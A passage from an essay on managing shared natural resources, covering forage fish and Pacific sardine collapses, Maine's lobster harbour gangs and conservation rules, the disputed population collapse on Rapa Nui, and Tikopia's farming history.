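One way to test that possibility is to look at other species. *Fishing amplifies forage fish population collapses* (Essington, Moriarty and colleagues, 2015) compared 55 stocks of sardines, anchovies, herring and similar small fish around the world. Of these, 27 had collapsed at some point, which the paper defined as falling below a quarter of the stock's average size.

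For 15 of those stocks, the researchers could separate the catch from the growth the stock would have had without fishing. Natural growth fell sharply in the last two or three years before a collapse, until the average stock would have shrunk slightly even without fishing. Boats kept catching a large share of the remaining fish and cut back only after the collapse. The researchers then recalculated each stock's history with no fishing in the two years before its collapse. Only four of the 15 would still have collapsed, and the average low point would have been six times higher.

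A simple calculation shows how the delay harms the stock. Suppose bad conditions shrink a stock of 100 fish by 20% a year for five years. Without fishing, 33 remain. If a fleet takes 15 every year, none are left by the fourth year. If the fleet stops once a season begins with fewer than 50 fish, it fishes for two years and 19 remain.

Essington and colleagues also simulated populations whose growth varied as much as that of the real ones, to see what chance alone would have produced. The real stocks' lowest points were typically 44% below the simulated ones. More stocks also seemed to have collapsed at the same time than chance would explain, although the strength of that result depended on how low a stock had to fall to count as collapsed. Collapses did not last longer than expected. So fishing seems to make collapses deeper and more frequent, but recovery depends largely on natural conditions.

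These results rest on reconstructed stock sizes, and the calculation for the 15 collapsed stocks removes only the last two years of fishing. They still weaken the idea that the fleets were blameless because fish stocks vary naturally. In another simulation, suspending fishing whenever a stock fell below half its average size prevented 64% of the collapses and reduced the average catch by only 1.7%. For a species whose numbers crash naturally, restraint matters most in the bad years, when a fleet with boats and factories to pay for has the most reason to keep fishing.

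### The sardines' second decline

The sardines began to recover in the late 1970s, and by 1990 their numbers were growing by around 30% a year. Fishing resumed, this time under rules that allow for natural swings. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Action in Development* sets out the formula that this body, which manages the fishery off the US west coast, has used to set the catch:

allowed catch = (stock − 150,000 tonnes) × a percentage between 5 and 20 × 0.87

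The percentage depends on recent sea temperature, and 0.87 is the estimated share of the stock in US waters. At 15%, the catch limit for a stock of a million tonnes would be about 111,000 tonnes, or 11% of the fish. For a stock of 200,000 tonnes, it would be about 6,500 tonnes, or 3%. When the stock falls to 150,000 tonnes, fishing aimed at sardines stops. The catch may not exceed 200,000 tonnes however large the stock is, which is less than a third of what boats landed in 1936–37.

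The stock fell below the 150,000-tonne line anyway, and the main fishery closed on 1 July 2015. In 2019 the estimate dropped below 50,000 tonnes. The Federal Register (2025) gives an estimate of 30,158 tonnes for the 2025–26 season and a catch limit of 2,200 tonnes, which allows for sardines that boats catch while fishing for other species. The council's scientists made no new assessment in 2026 because they were reviewing their survey methods, and the council's *Coastal Pelagic Species Management Team Report on Pacific Sardine Harvest Specifications* (2026) reused the 2025 figure. Staff at the Oregon Department of Fish and Wildlife (2026) recommended adopting the federal measures that keep the main fishery closed through at least June 2027.

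The fish have not come back after more than ten years of closure. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Review of Management Provisions for Pacific Sardine* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has a strong understanding of why. We would expect a long slump even with little American fishing if natural conditions control recovery. The long slump is much weaker evidence about how the decline began, because boats were still fishing as the stock fell towards the cutoff.

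The estimate may also cover too few fish. For decades, managers assumed there were separate northern and southern groups of sardines, and counted only the northern one. Recent genetic studies suggest there is a single population that stretches from the Gulf of California to Canada. The council scheduled a final vote for November 2026 on whether to manage all the sardines in US waters as one stock. A new assessment is planned for 2027.

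### The harbour gangs of Maine

Lobster fishermen in Maine need a state licence, but a licence alone has rarely been enough to let someone fish from a harbour. In *The Lobster Gangs of Maine* (1988), the anthropologist James Acheson called the people who fish from the same harbour a "harbour gang". A newcomer has to win the gang's acceptance, which is easiest for someone from a local fishing family. He may then set traps only in the stretch of sea that the gang treats as its own, although state law does not recognise these territories.

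The gangs defend them anyway. A fisherman who finds a stranger's trap in the gang's water may warn the owner by tying a couple of half-hitches of rope around the buoy or leaving the trap's door open. If the traps stay, somebody cuts the line between trap and buoy so that the owner can't find the trap. Cutting someone else's gear is a crime, and people usually do it in secret. Victims seldom go to the police, though they may cut some traps themselves. The penalties start small and grow, as Ostrom's design principles recommend, but a person punished by mistake has nobody to appeal to.

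Most mainland gangs guarded the water near their harbour closely and shared the outer grounds with their neighbours. A few gangs, mostly on islands, defended their whole boundary and let in few new members. Acheson found that fishermen in these defended areas caught more and larger lobsters and earned more. This suggests that excluding outsiders helped, though islanders may also have started with better grounds. Territories did less to limit competition within a gang, because a member who set more traps could still take lobsters that others would have caught. Some island gangs agreed to limit traps, and the state later imposed a limit along the whole coast.

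In 1917, Maine fishermen began cutting a V-shaped notch in the tails of females carrying eggs. Nobody may land a notched lobster, even when she no longer carries eggs. The notch also lets anyone on the dock see whether a fisherman has followed the rule. In the 1930s, fishermen and legislators agreed to protect lobsters with a body shell longer than 128 mm, because large females lay many more eggs. Lobsters must also meet a minimum size of about 83 mm.

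Owning a territory can't fully explain why fishermen accepted these rules. Young lobsters drift and swim for four to six weeks before they settle on the bottom, according to a stock overview by the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission (2025), which coordinates fishing rules among the east-coast states. Many of a notched female's offspring will therefore grow up in another gang's water. A gang that notched alone would bear the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit, so the practice needed support all along the coast. Territories may have helped by giving fishermen a stake in the future and neighbours who were watching them.

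### Warm water and missing cod

Lobsters in the Gulf of Maine multiplied from the late 1980s. According to the commission, combined annual landings from the Gulf and Georges Bank, a smaller offshore ground, averaged 35 million pounds during a stable period in the 1980s and 146 million between 2012 and 2018. Admirers of the harbor gangs and of V-notching could cite this growth as evidence that lobstermen had saved their own fishery.

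The timing does not fit that account well, because notching was already about 70 years old when the boom began, and the maximum size limit about 50. The ocean had changed more recently. The Gulf warmed quickly, which helped more young lobsters survive, and fishing had removed most of the cod and other large fish that eat lobsters. On this view, the collapse of the cod fishery contributed to the lobster boom.

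In *Climate vulnerability and resilience in the most valuable North American fishery*, Le Bris, Mills and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much each cause contributed. They compared the Gulf with southern New England, where the water is warmer, notching was voluntary and less common, and no maximum size applied until 2008. The lobster population there collapsed while the Gulf's boomed. The researchers modeled both stocks together, with temperature, predators and fishing affecting how lobsters grow, breed and die. They checked that the model could reproduce the past, then changed one factor at a time.

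In the model, lobster numbers in the Gulf of Maine rose by 515% between 1985 and 2014, and those in southern New England fell by 78% between 1997 and 2014. When the researchers held temperatures at their 1984–1999 average, numbers changed much less in both regions. The Gulf's increase would have been 434% if large predators had stayed as common as before, and 242% with southern New England's weaker protection for large and breeding lobsters. Under Maine's rules, numbers in southern New England would have fallen by 57%.

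Maine's conservation rules multiplied its final lobster stock by 1.8. The stock grew by 515%, to 6.15 times its starting size, whereas without the rules it would have grown by 242%, to 3.42 times. In the south, the same rules would have left 43% of the lobsters instead of 22%, or nearly twice as many. The proportional effect of conservation was similar in both places, but temperature determined whether the stock grew or collapsed.

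That is probably the best available answer, though it comes from a model and only two regions. Southern New England also had an outbreak of shell disease in 1998 and kept more of the small predators that eat young lobsters. Le Bris and colleagues used the model to test notching and the maximum size, but not the harbour gangs. They credit informal territories with encouraging fishermen to support conservation, but they take that from earlier research, so someone could accept all their numbers and still doubt that the gangs made much difference.

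### Landings since the peak

Maine's lobster catch has fallen for most of the past decade. The Sun Journal (2026) reports that it dropped 40.5% from its peak of 132.6 million pounds in 2016 to almost 79 million in 2025. That was the first year below 80 million since 2008. The 2025 catch still sold for $461 million, although after inflation that was close to the value of the 2008 catch.

Some of the latest drop came from less fishing. According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *2025 Maine Commercial Fisheries Value Again Tops $600 Million*, crews made over 21,000 fewer trips in 2025 than in 2024, a fall of nearly 10%. The catch fell by about the same proportion, so the average trip landed roughly as much as before. The department blamed inflation, uncertainty about tariffs and a late moult, the shedding of shells that normally brings new lobsters into the summer catch. Its commissioner,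 Carl Wilson, also described the decline as a return to normal after the boom of the 2010s, Saving Seafood reported.

The number of lobsters in the Gulf and on Georges Bank fell too, by 34% between 2018 and 2023, according to the commission's 2025 assessment. E&E News' *New England lobster populations fall amid overfishing* quotes the assessment's finding that fishing was "just above the exploitation threshold", which officially counts as overfishing. The commission sets this threshold so that the share of lobsters caught was below it in about three-quarters of the years since 2009, when the current period of high abundance began. Crossing it is a warning that fishing has become heavy by recent standards, but does not prove that boats are taking more than the stock can replace.

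Industry groups objected that the assessment overstated the role of fishing, according to National Fisherman's *Lobstermen push back on ASMFC overfishing claim* (2025). The Maine Lobstermen's Community Alliance's *Lobster Stock Assessment Finds Abundance Down, Fishery Strong* attributes the decline largely to the environment and cites the assessment's description of water temperature as the "primary influence". The commission's overview makes the narrower claim that temperature matters most among the environmental variables. It also rates bottom temperatures in the Gulf as still favourable for lobsters. Warming may well have contributed to the decline, especially close to shore, but the assessment doesn't rule out fishing as a cause.

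### The fight over the minimum size

Even if the climate caused most of the decline, fishermen could respond by protecting more breeding lobsters. The commission adopted a plan to do this in 2023, after surveys found few newly settled lobsters for several years. If the number of lobsters about to reach legal size fell by 35%, the minimum size in the inshore Gulf would go up, at first by a sixteenth of an inch. More females could then breed before reaching legal size.

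The decline passed the trigger in October 2023, within months of the plan's approval. Fishermen protested that the increase would reduce their income and might disrupt trade with Canada, which shares the market. The commission repealed it in May 2025, before it took effect. Five months later, the stock assessment found overfishing. In the Maine Department of Marine Resources' *Statement from DMR Commissioner on ASMFC American Lobster Benchmark Stock Assessment*, Wilson replied that overfishing was "technically occurring" but had not prompted immediate action.

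The fishermen could point to southern New England, where increases in the minimum size sharply reduced the share of lobsters caught in 2003, but the stock kept shrinking. However, parts of that region had become too warm for young lobsters to survive, which is not yet true of most of the Gulf of Maine. Le Bris and colleagues expected warming to reduce the Gulf's stock by 40% to 62% from its 2014 level by 2050, and found that protecting large breeding females would make the decline smaller. They did not test the proposed increase in the minimum size, so it remains uncertain how much it would have helped.

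The repeal is a poor sign for an institution known for restraint. Ostrom's principles call for users to have a say in their rules. Maine's fishermen used their say to protect large lobsters in the 1930s, but in 2025 they used it to block a small sacrifice that the plan had specified in advance. The older protections remain in force, so the rules have not collapsed. However, the fishermen kept those rules during a long boom, and they have not yet shown that they will tighten them during a decline.

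At a fishermen's meeting in March 2026, state scientists reported fewer larval, juvenile and undersized lobsters (The Working Waterfront, 2026). In October, *Decline in baby Maine lobsters is warning to the fishery, study finds* (Leonard, 2026) described a University of Maine study that found an 80% drop in baby lobsters along the middle of the coast. Canada is considering changes to harvesting, and *Federal researchers say small harvesting changes may boost falling lobster catches* (Stevens, 2026) lists slightly shorter seasons, more protection for egg-laying females and new size limits among the options. Lobsters in the Gulf take about five years to grow a shell 53 mm long, and are then still at least one moult short of legal size, so fishermen would not notice a shortage of babies in 2026 until the early 2030s.

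## Rapa Nui and the disputed story of its collapse

The cod, sardine and lobster fisheries all have catch records, but Rapa Nui, also called Easter Island, has no written records before 1722, when three Dutch ships stopped there for a day. The island covers 164 km² in the south-east Pacific, about 2,000 km from its nearest inhabited neighbour. Polynesian voyagers settled it, most likely between 1150 and 1280. Their descendants, the Rapanui, carved hundreds of giant stone statues called moai and raised many of them on stone platforms. When the Dutch came, the island had almost no trees and perhaps 3,000 people. Later visitors wondered how so few people, with so little wood, could have moved statues that weighed as much as 80 tons.

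### The traditional account

Paul Bahn and John Flenley's *Easter Island, Earth Island* (1992) and Jared Diamond's *Collapse* (2005) popularised the best-known account of Rapa Nui's collapse. In this account, the island once had a palm forest and, in some versions, about 15,000 people. Islanders cleared palms for fields and felled more to move their statues. The loss of trees let soil wash away, which shrank harvests, and left no timber for canoes, so people caught fewer fish. Hunger led to war and cannibalism, and most of the population died in the 1600s. DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt (2021), in *Triumph of the Commons*, quote Diamond as writing that the islanders saw "their complex society spiral into chaos and cannibalism".

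Archaeologists had found some support for the story of collapse. Pollen in lake mud showed that the island once had a forest. Fish bones were rarer in later rubbish heaps. Around 1500 a new stone tool shaped like a spearhead appeared, and many people moved into caves and fortified dwellings.

The traditional account contains two collapses, one of the forest and one of the population. The forest certainly collapsed. People can lose a forest without dying out, so evidence of deforestation does not by itself show that the population collapsed, though it is often presented that way. Most of the recent research is about whether the Rapanui lost a large part of their population before 1722.

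### Brander and Taylor's model

The economists Brander and Taylor (1998), in *The Simple Economics of Easter Island*, turned the traditional account into two equations. They started from the Gordon–Schaefer fishery model and let the number of harvesters rise and fall with the food supply:

dS/dt = rS(1 − S/K) − abLS

dL/dt = L(n + f·abS)

The left-hand sides are the changes in the resource and in the population over a decade. The other terms are:

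- S is the stock, which here means the forest and soil together.
- K is the largest size the stock can reach, set at 12,000 units.
- r is the rate at which a small stock regrows, 0.04 or 4% a decade.
- L is the number of people, all of whom work.
- a is the fraction of the stock that one person working full-time would harvest in a decade, 0.00001.
- b is the share of their work that people put into harvesting, 0.4. The rest goes into houses, tools and statues.
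- n is births minus deaths without the resource, −0.1, so a population with nothing to harvest would shrink by 10% a decade.
- f measures how strongly food raises births or lowers deaths, and is set at 4.

Each person therefore harvests abS units a decade, and the whole population harvests abLS. Brander and Taylor assumed open access, so people keep putting 40% of their work into harvesting however little of the resource is left.

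The island is in a steady state when neither its population nor its stock is changing. The population stops changing when f·abS equals 0.1, which happens at a stock of 6,250 units. Each person then gets 0.025 units a decade, just enough for births to match deaths. The stock stops changing when its growth equals the harvest, which at 6,250 units requires 0.04 × (1 − 6,250/12,000) = 0.000004L, or a population L of about 4,790.

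In the model, the population overshoots that state. Forty settlers arrive on an untouched island with plentiful food, and their numbers grow by about 9% a decade. Some 900 years later there are about 10,000 people, and the stock of forest and soil is down to roughly 6,250 units, so births only just match deaths. But the islanders harvest 250 units a decade while the stock regrows by only 120, so about half of what they eat comes from running it down. Food per person then drops below the replacement level and the population shrinks. The model gives about 3,800 people in 1722 and 3,400 in 1774, compared with visitors' estimates of around 3,000 and 2,000.

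Most Polynesian settlers cleared a lot of forest, but Brander and Taylor argued that other large islands had no comparable crash because their palms grew faster. They identified Rapa Nui's palm as the Chilean wine palm, which takes 40 to 60 years to bear fruit. The coconut and the Fiji fan palm, which are common elsewhere in Polynesia, take seven to ten. They roughly translated this difference into a regrowth rate of 0.04 for Rapa Nui and 0.35 for the other islands, and kept everything else in their model the same.

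| | Slow regrowth (r = 0.04) | Fast regrowth (r = 0.35) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak population | about 10,000 | 42,245 |
| Steady-state population | about 4,790 | 41,927 |
| Peak above steady state | about 110% | 0.8% |

A slow-growing forest is a large store built up over a very long time. A population can live off that store for centuries, and by the time food gets scarce, there are already far more people than the forest's yearly growth can feed. When the resource regrows quickly, the stock soon adjusts to the current number of people. Food per person then falls as the population grows, so births slow early and the population levels off near its limit. Faster regrowth supports more people in the end, but each person still gets 0.025 units a decade.

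The equations also offer a possible explanation for the 12 Polynesian islands that people once settled but that were empty when Europeans arrived. If an island's forest and soil could never exceed 6,250 units, births could never match deaths, and the settlers would eventually die out. All but one of the 12 islands have relatively little capacity to support people.

Brander and Taylor's model appears to fit Rapa Nui's history well partly because they put the first settlement at about AD 400, as many archaeologists then did. If the same 40 settlers arrive in 1200 instead, the model produces no crash by 1722. The population that year is roughly 3,500 and still growing, and almost nine-tenths of the forest and soil remains. The Dutch found a population close to that size but a very different landscape. Other parameter values could produce a crash even with the later settlement date, but the original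 values no longer reproduce the island's history, and that match was the main evidence Brander and Taylor offered for their explanation.

### Whether an owner would have saved the forest

Brander and Taylor doubted that the islanders could have changed their rules in time. They estimated that the forest shrank by at most 5% over an adult lifetime, so people may not have noticed. Anyone who planted a palm would probably have died before it bore fruit.

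Good and Reuveny (2006), in *The fate of Easter Island*, found that property rights, and even optimal management, might not have averted the collapse. The low growth rate makes this plausible. A stock that grows by at most 4% a decade returns about 0.4% a year, less than a tenth of the return on Clark's blue whales, so even a fairly patient owner has reason to deplete it.

If Good and Reuveny are right, even the traditional account is a poor example of Hardin's tragedy, because a single owner might have left the same bare hills. Their result depends on a model in which overuse leads to a crash, so it can't help settle whether a crash happened.

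### How the palms disappeared

Early studies of sediment cores from the island's crater lakes seemed to show that the forest vanished suddenly. Later researchers found gaps and disturbed layers in those cores, which can make a slow change look abrupt. *Triumph of the Commons* reviews newer cores and concludes that deforestation took centuries, went faster in some places than others, and began with a thinner forest than many had assumed.

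People caused much of the forest loss. Charcoal in the sediments shows that they burned the vegetation, and they had good reason to, because the island's old volcanic soil is poor and burning palms gave the first crops nutrients. The popular story gives a different motive. Farmers who replace a forest with sweet potatoes are trading one resource for another, and may do so whether or not they have rivals. *Triumph of the Commons* also cites experiments showing that moai could be moved without timber, and points out that palm wood is soft and would probably have been crushed under the larger ones.

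The settlers also brought the Polynesian rat, which eats palm seeds. Hunt and Lipo (2025), in *Reassessing the Role of Polynesian Rats (Rattus exulans) in Rapa Nui*, modelled the rats' spread and calculated that the population could have reached 11.2 million within 47 years. They also calculated that rats eating 95% of the seeds would have been enough to stop the palms regenerating. When they counted rat bones from excavations at Anakena, a beach on the north coast, they found that the number fell by 93% over time. In their view, this contradicts the idea that hungry islanders turned to rats once other food ran out.

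Andreas Mieth and Hans-Rudolf Bork disagreed, arguing in 2010 that rats had a negligible effect compared with people. Hunt and Lipo reply that such critics rely on misleading comparisons with continents and misunderstand how seed-eating affects a forest. The rat model is evidence only of what could have happened. Spread over the whole island, 11.2 million rats would be about 680 per hectare. The bones are ambiguous too, since islanders would also have eaten fewer rats if rats became scarce once the palm nuts were gone.

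Rats that eat seeds don't kill grown palms, so a forest with no seedlings could have stood for many decades, though people with fire could have cleared it much sooner. People could also have burned a forest for centuries without losing it if the seedlings had kept coming back. Hunt and Lipo describe the two causes as working together, although Binghamton University, where Lipo works, reported that their study gave rats perhaps the greater role.

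If rats did eat most of the seeds, an agreement to fell fewer palms would only have delayed their loss. The islanders would first have had to realise that the rats were the problem, then guard seedlings from them for decades, which is much harder to organise than a limit on cutting.

### Whether losing the palms hurt people

*Triumph of the Commons* argues that losing the forest did little damage to people. There is little evidence that palms were an important food, and their wood was no good for canoes. Chickens the settlers brought with them made up for the wild birds that died out. Only about 5% of the island is severely eroded today, and much of that dates from sheep ranching after European contact. The Rapanui replaced the forest with walled plots and rock gardens, where they spread stones over the soil or mixed them into it. The stones keep moisture in, shelter plants from wind, even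 out the temperature and slowly release minerals. Soil samples from these gardens contain more nutrients than the surrounding ground.

Other research is less reassuring. *Ecology of the collapse of Rapa Nui society* (Lima, Gayo and colleagues, 2020) points to studies showing widespread soil erosion between 1200 and 1650, and to the loss of fresh water and nutrients that the forest had helped to maintain. Other trees disappeared along with the palms. Geneticists who otherwise reject the traditional account still say that a shortage of wood for canoes ended long voyages and left the Rapanui isolated.

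Rock gardens show that the islanders were inventive farmers, and they are evidence that the Rapanui coped with poor soil. But people don't usually haul stones onto fields that already yield plenty with less work, so the gardens are much weaker evidence that losing the forest did them no harm.

### Fifteen genomes

A population crash in the 1600s should have left traces in the DNA of later generations. In *Ancient Rapanui genomes reveal resilience and pre-European contact with the Americas*, Moreno-Mayar, Sousa da Mota and colleagues (2024) looked for these traces in the remains of 15 Rapanui. The remains, which two collectors had taken from the island by 1935, are now in a Paris museum. The researchers concluded from radiocarbon dates and museum records that these people had probably been born before the 1860s, and they assumed births around 1800 for their analysis.

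The method relies on the fact that parents pass on DNA in long blocks, which break up a little more with each generation. In a small population, many people inherit the same blocks from the same few ancestors, so certain genetic variants turn up together more often than they would by chance. Because long blocks don't last, variants far apart on a chromosome carry information about recent generations, and variants close together about older ones.

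Moreno-Mayar and colleagues used these patterns to estimate the effective population size over the past 100 generations. This is the size of an idealised population that would show the same amount of random genetic change. Its rises and falls indicate when a population grew or shrank, though it isn't a head count. The estimate was lowest about 28 generations, or 800 years, before the 15 people were born, which roughly fits a small group of founders. It then rose steadily, with no dip in the 1600s.

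Different population histories can produce the same curve. The Rapanui's Native American ancestry, about 10% of the total and from contact that the team dated to between 1250 and 1430, also complicates the calculation. So the researchers simulated many populations, each with a bottleneck at settlement and a possible second one later. They varied the dates, severity and growth rate, and ran the same analysis on the simulated DNA. The simulated populations that best matched the real data had no second bottleneck and grew by less than 0.3% a year. Simulations in which only 10% to 50% of the people survived a second bottleneck did not fit.

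A fall from 15,000 people to 3,000 leaves 20% of the population. In Brander and Taylor's model, the population in 1722 is 38% of its peak, although the decline takes about four centuries. Both falls are as deep as those the genetic analysis rejects.

The simulations don't exclude a smaller fall, such as one from 4,500 to 3,000, which would leave two-thirds of the population. The team's second test, which used stretches of DNA that are identical on both copies of a chromosome, ruled out only falls that left 20% or less. The case against a loss of four-fifths is therefore stronger than the case against a loss of half. These methods would probably miss a famine or war that killed one person in five, though it could have been a catastrophe for those who lived through it.

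### Declines in the radiocarbon record

Lima and colleagues think the population declined more than once before Europeans came, and that a drier climate helped cause the declines. They collected 244 radiocarbon dates from 95 archaeological sites. More people light more fires and leave more remains, so the number of dated remains from each period roughly tracks population. Because each radiocarbon date is a range of possible years, they added up the probabilities for each year. The total fell between 1430 and 1550, again between 1640 and 1700, and a third time after the Dutch visit.

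They then tried to reproduce this index with a simple model in which a population grows until it reaches a fixed limit, and the model accounted for 61% of the variation. When the limit could change with the amount of palm pollen or with a climate index linked to drought, the figure rose to 90%. They argue that a small drop in harvests can harm a population close to its limit but would hardly affect a growing one. They regard deforestation as a result of the demand for farmland, not a cause of the declines. Their account is therefore a third position, in which the population fell but the islanders did not destroy themselves by felling trees.

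DiNapoli, Crema and colleagues (2021), in *Approximate Bayesian Computation of radiocarbon and paleoenvironmental record shows population resilience*, answered that the declines might not be real. Radiocarbon years don't convert evenly into calendar years. The conversion curve is steep from about 1375 to 1500, and the way Lima and colleagues processed their dates tends to produce a false peak there, followed by a false decline.

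DiNapoli and colleagues used 201 dates and simulated the index that each of four growth models would produce, including the errors from conversion and the small sample. The dips in the real index all fell within the simulated range, and the researchers concluded that the population had held up well. But the four models, with and without effects of palms and climate, fitted about equally well, and the researchers accepted that their sample might be too small to distinguish them. Their criticism makes the fall after 1430 doubtful, but it doesn't show that the population was stable, because a moderate decline could go undetected in the same small sample.

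### The long drought

The evidence for a drier climate has since become stronger. In 2025, Balascio, Bradley and colleagues published *Prolonged drought on Rapa Nui during the decline of megalithic monument construction*, a study of ancient leaf wax preserved in the mud of a wetland and a crater lake. Plants make this wax with hydrogen from rainwater, and on Rapa Nui the mix of heavier and lighter hydrogen in rain varies with how much rain falls. The wax from both sites showed a lasting drought that began in the mid-16th century. According to data published with the study, average rainfall between 1550 and 1720 was 600 to 800 millimetres a year lower than in the previous three centuries.

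Using two sites helps because the island's sediments are hard to interpret. *A multi-decadal geochemical record from Rano Aroi (Easter Island/Rapa Nui)* (2021) lists coarse dating, gaps and mixed layers among the problems.

Such a large fall in rainfall would have strained the islanders whatever they had done to the forest. But the drought fits only part of Lima and colleagues' account. The first population decline they describe started in 1430, more than a century before the leaf waxes show a drought, and only the second came in the middle of it.

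The drought coincided with a decline in statue building and with new religious practices. Supporters of the traditional account had taken the end of carving as a sign that society was falling apart, but people with less food and water may decide to stop making statues without their society falling apart. Even the end of carving is disputed, since DiNapoli and his co-authors cite dates suggesting work on the platforms continued until after Europeans arrived.

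Columbia Climate School's *What Really Happened on Easter Island?* (2025) presents the drought study as evidence that communities adapted. The Rapanui had a water supply that didn't depend on streams or lakes. Rain soaks through the island's porous rock and seeps out along the shore, where they built stone-lined wells to catch it before it mixed with the sea. The wells would have supplied drinking water, but they probably couldn't have watered many fields.

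### How many people the gardens could feed

If Rapa Nui never had more than a few thousand people, there was no great crash to explain. In *Island-wide characterization of agricultural production challenges the demographic collapse hypothesis*, Davis, DiNapoli and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate the island's maximum population from the area of its rock gardens. An earlier survey had used satellite images to estimate that gardens covered between 4.9 and 21.1 km², but its accuracy was low and it had mistaken some roads and lava flows for gardens. The new team used short-wave infrared images, which better distinguish minerals and moisture levels. They trained a program on gardens they had visited, ran it on the whole island, removed obvious errors by hand and found 0.76 km² of gardens.

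The team then worked out how many people that area could feed on sweet potatoes. Their most generous assumptions gave 3,901 people. The average of their estimates was about 2,000, to which they added 50% for fish and other crops. The total, about 3,000, matched the population in early visitors' accounts.

However, the paper's population table mistakenly converts 0.76 km² to 760 hectares instead of 76. Binghamton University, where some of the team work, gives the area as about 180 acres, which agrees with 76 hectares. With the correct area, the same yields feed at most 390 people. The average is about 200, or 300 with fish and other crops included.

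That is a tenth of the number of people who lived there in 1722, so either most of their food came from other sources or the survey missed most of the gardens. Either way, the area of the surviving gardens can't set an upper limit on the population, and the survey can't rule out a past population of 6,000. It is evidence that the older maps counted too much land as gardens, so estimates of 16,000 or 17,000 people that relied on large garden areas have lost some of their support.

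Critics had already made related objections without mentioning the arithmetic. According to Science News' *A new study challenges the idea*, the archaeologist Christopher Stevenson said the program had not been trained on upland gardens and so missed those on the slopes of the largest volcano. Sarah Sherwood and Jo Anne Van Tilburg said the study ignored other kinds of farming. Davis and colleagues acknowledged that modern building and ploughing had disturbed about 25 km² of the island and probably destroyed some gardens, though they thought not many.

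Hunt and Lipo co-wrote the garden survey, the rat model, the reply to Lima and colleagues and *Triumph of the Commons*, and they had argued against the idea of "ecocide" as early as 2009. The agreement among these four papers is therefore not independent confirmation. The genetic study comes from a separate group using a different kind of evidence, and it is the best reason to reject a population collapse in the 1600s.

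### Did the islanders meet Ostrom's principles?

In *Triumph of the Commons*, DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt deny the collapse and argue that the Rapanui avoided ruin because they managed their common-pool resources much as Ostrom's design principles recommend. The paper discusses six of the eight principles. It has no section on whether those who gained more also contributed more, or on whether the people who lived under the rules could change them.

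They see evidence of clear boundaries in the remains of small communities, each with its own houses, ovens and gardens around a platform. They cite skeletons, which have many injuries but few fatal ones, as evidence of penalties that start small. They suggest that moving statues helped people keep watch on each other, because a group had to haul its moai from the quarry across its neighbours' land, where everyone could see who was pulling. As evidence of coordination between groups, they note that most of the island's statue stone came from a single unwalled quarry, where several groups seem to have worked at the same time.

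Some of this is persuasive. The clusters of houses suggest separate communities, and the French explorer La Pérouse described districts of that kind in 1786. The rest depends heavily on interpretation. A healed skull fracture could come from a punishment, a feud or a fall, and the bone would look much the same. An open quarry could mean that groups had agreed to share it, or that anyone could use it without an agreement. Although stone doesn't grow back, there was enough of it that nobody needed a rule.

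Their witnesses also came late. Johann Reinhold Forster, who arrived with Captain Cook in 1774, wrote that a young man who wanted to farm could simply occupy and clear a piece of land, which is evidence against firm boundaries, at least for farmland. Eugène Eyraud, who described noisy quarrels that seldom came to blows, arrived more than a century after the Dutch. DiNapoli, Lipo and Hunt suggest that few resources on the island were worth fighting over. If so, the islanders may have been peaceful because they had little to compete for, not because they governed their resources well.

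The palms are the most awkward part of the argument because they are the one resource that certainly collapsed. *Triumph of the Commons* argues that Polynesians elsewhere knew how to tend useful trees, so the Rapanui would have managed their palms if the palms had mattered. By that reasoning, no community could ever fail to protect a valuable resource, because losing it would prove that it had no value.

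Ostrom drew her principles from cases in which researchers had read the rules or interviewed the people who followed them. On Rapa Nui, archaeologists have wells, walls and bones. Those can show that people farmed the island for centuries and rarely killed each other, but not who decided how much anyone could take or what happened to a person who took more. The authors present their account as a model and the principles as hypotheses, which is fair, because the evidence is compatible with six of the principles but doesn't test them well. Brander and Taylor similarly allowed that differences in institutions might explain why Polynesian islands had such different histories. On Tikopia, for example, people deliberately limited their own numbers.

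### The slave raids and epidemics

Nobody disputes that the Rapanui population collapsed after Europeans arrived. Early visitors had already done harm by killing islanders and bringing diseases that were new to them. Between 1722 and 1774, almost all the statues came down and estimates of the population fell from about 3,000 to 2,000, though both estimates came from short visits. According to Brander and Taylor, a reliable estimate put the population at about 3,000 again by 1862.

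In 1862 and 1863 slave traders from Peru seized about a third of the islanders. Many of the captives died of smallpox. After other countries condemned the raids, a few survivors returned home and brought the disease with them. The epidemic killed most of the people who had escaped the traders. In 1877 there were 111 people on Rapa Nui, fewer than 4% of the population 15 years earlier.

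## Tikopia and the cost of living within limits

Tikopia is a volcanic island of 4.6 km² in the south-east of the Solomon Islands, about 1/36 the size of Rapa Nui. Around 1,200 people lived there when the anthropologist Raymond Firth studied it in the late 1920s, which made it roughly 14 times as crowded as Rapa Nui had been in 1722. The nearest larger island is 225 km away, a dangerous trip by canoe.

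Writers who use Rapa Nui as a warning often cite Tikopia as the hopeful counterexample, an island whose people were running down their food supply but stopped in time. Takács-Sánta and Bódi (2016), in *Tikopia társadalma, amely elkerülte a közlegelők tragédiáját* ("Tikopia, the society that avoided the tragedy of the commons"), credit chiefs' orders, community pressure, shared knowledge and changed values. The islanders also kept their numbers down, partly by brutal means.

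### From burned forest to orchards

The archaeologists Patrick Kirch and Douglas Yen published the main excavations of Tikopia in 1982. In their account, the first settlers arrived around 900 BC, burned forest to make fields and ate many wild animals. By about 500 BC the fruit bats and most of the nesting birds had gone. Shells and bones become sparser in the later layers, and soil from the cleared hillsides washed onto the lowlands.

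Later generations largely gave up burning. They planted orchards of coconut, breadfruit, Tahitian chestnut and sago, layered like a rainforest but made up of edible species. They also raised pigs, probably to replace the lost wild meat, but around 1600 they killed every pig on the island. According to oral tradition, the pigs ate food that people needed, dug up gardens and were becoming a privilege of the chiefs. If an owner got the pork while the neighbours lost their crops, pigs posed much the same problem as Hardin's cattle.

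It is unclear how quickly the islanders changed their methods. Takács-Sánta and Bódi date the start of the shift to around 100 BC. Perez (2025), in *One Fish, Two Fish*, a master's thesis at the University of Hawaiʻi, dates the start of the same phase to around AD 1000 and says farming took its present form only after 1600. The islanders, now famous for their foresight, had therefore lived on Tikopia for at least 800 years, and perhaps more than twice as long, before they began to move away from the methods that had lost them the birds.

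### What the fish bones show

Takács-Sánta and Bódi also write that early settlers depleted the reef and that its fish had partly recovered by about 1600. Perez's thesis offers a way to check this. Heavy fishing tends to remove the biggest fish, so the average fish caught should get smaller. Perez measured 7,048 bones from the Kirch and Yen excavations, including spines, teeth and jaws from six kinds of reef fish, and 4,157 vertebrae that could have come from any bony fish.

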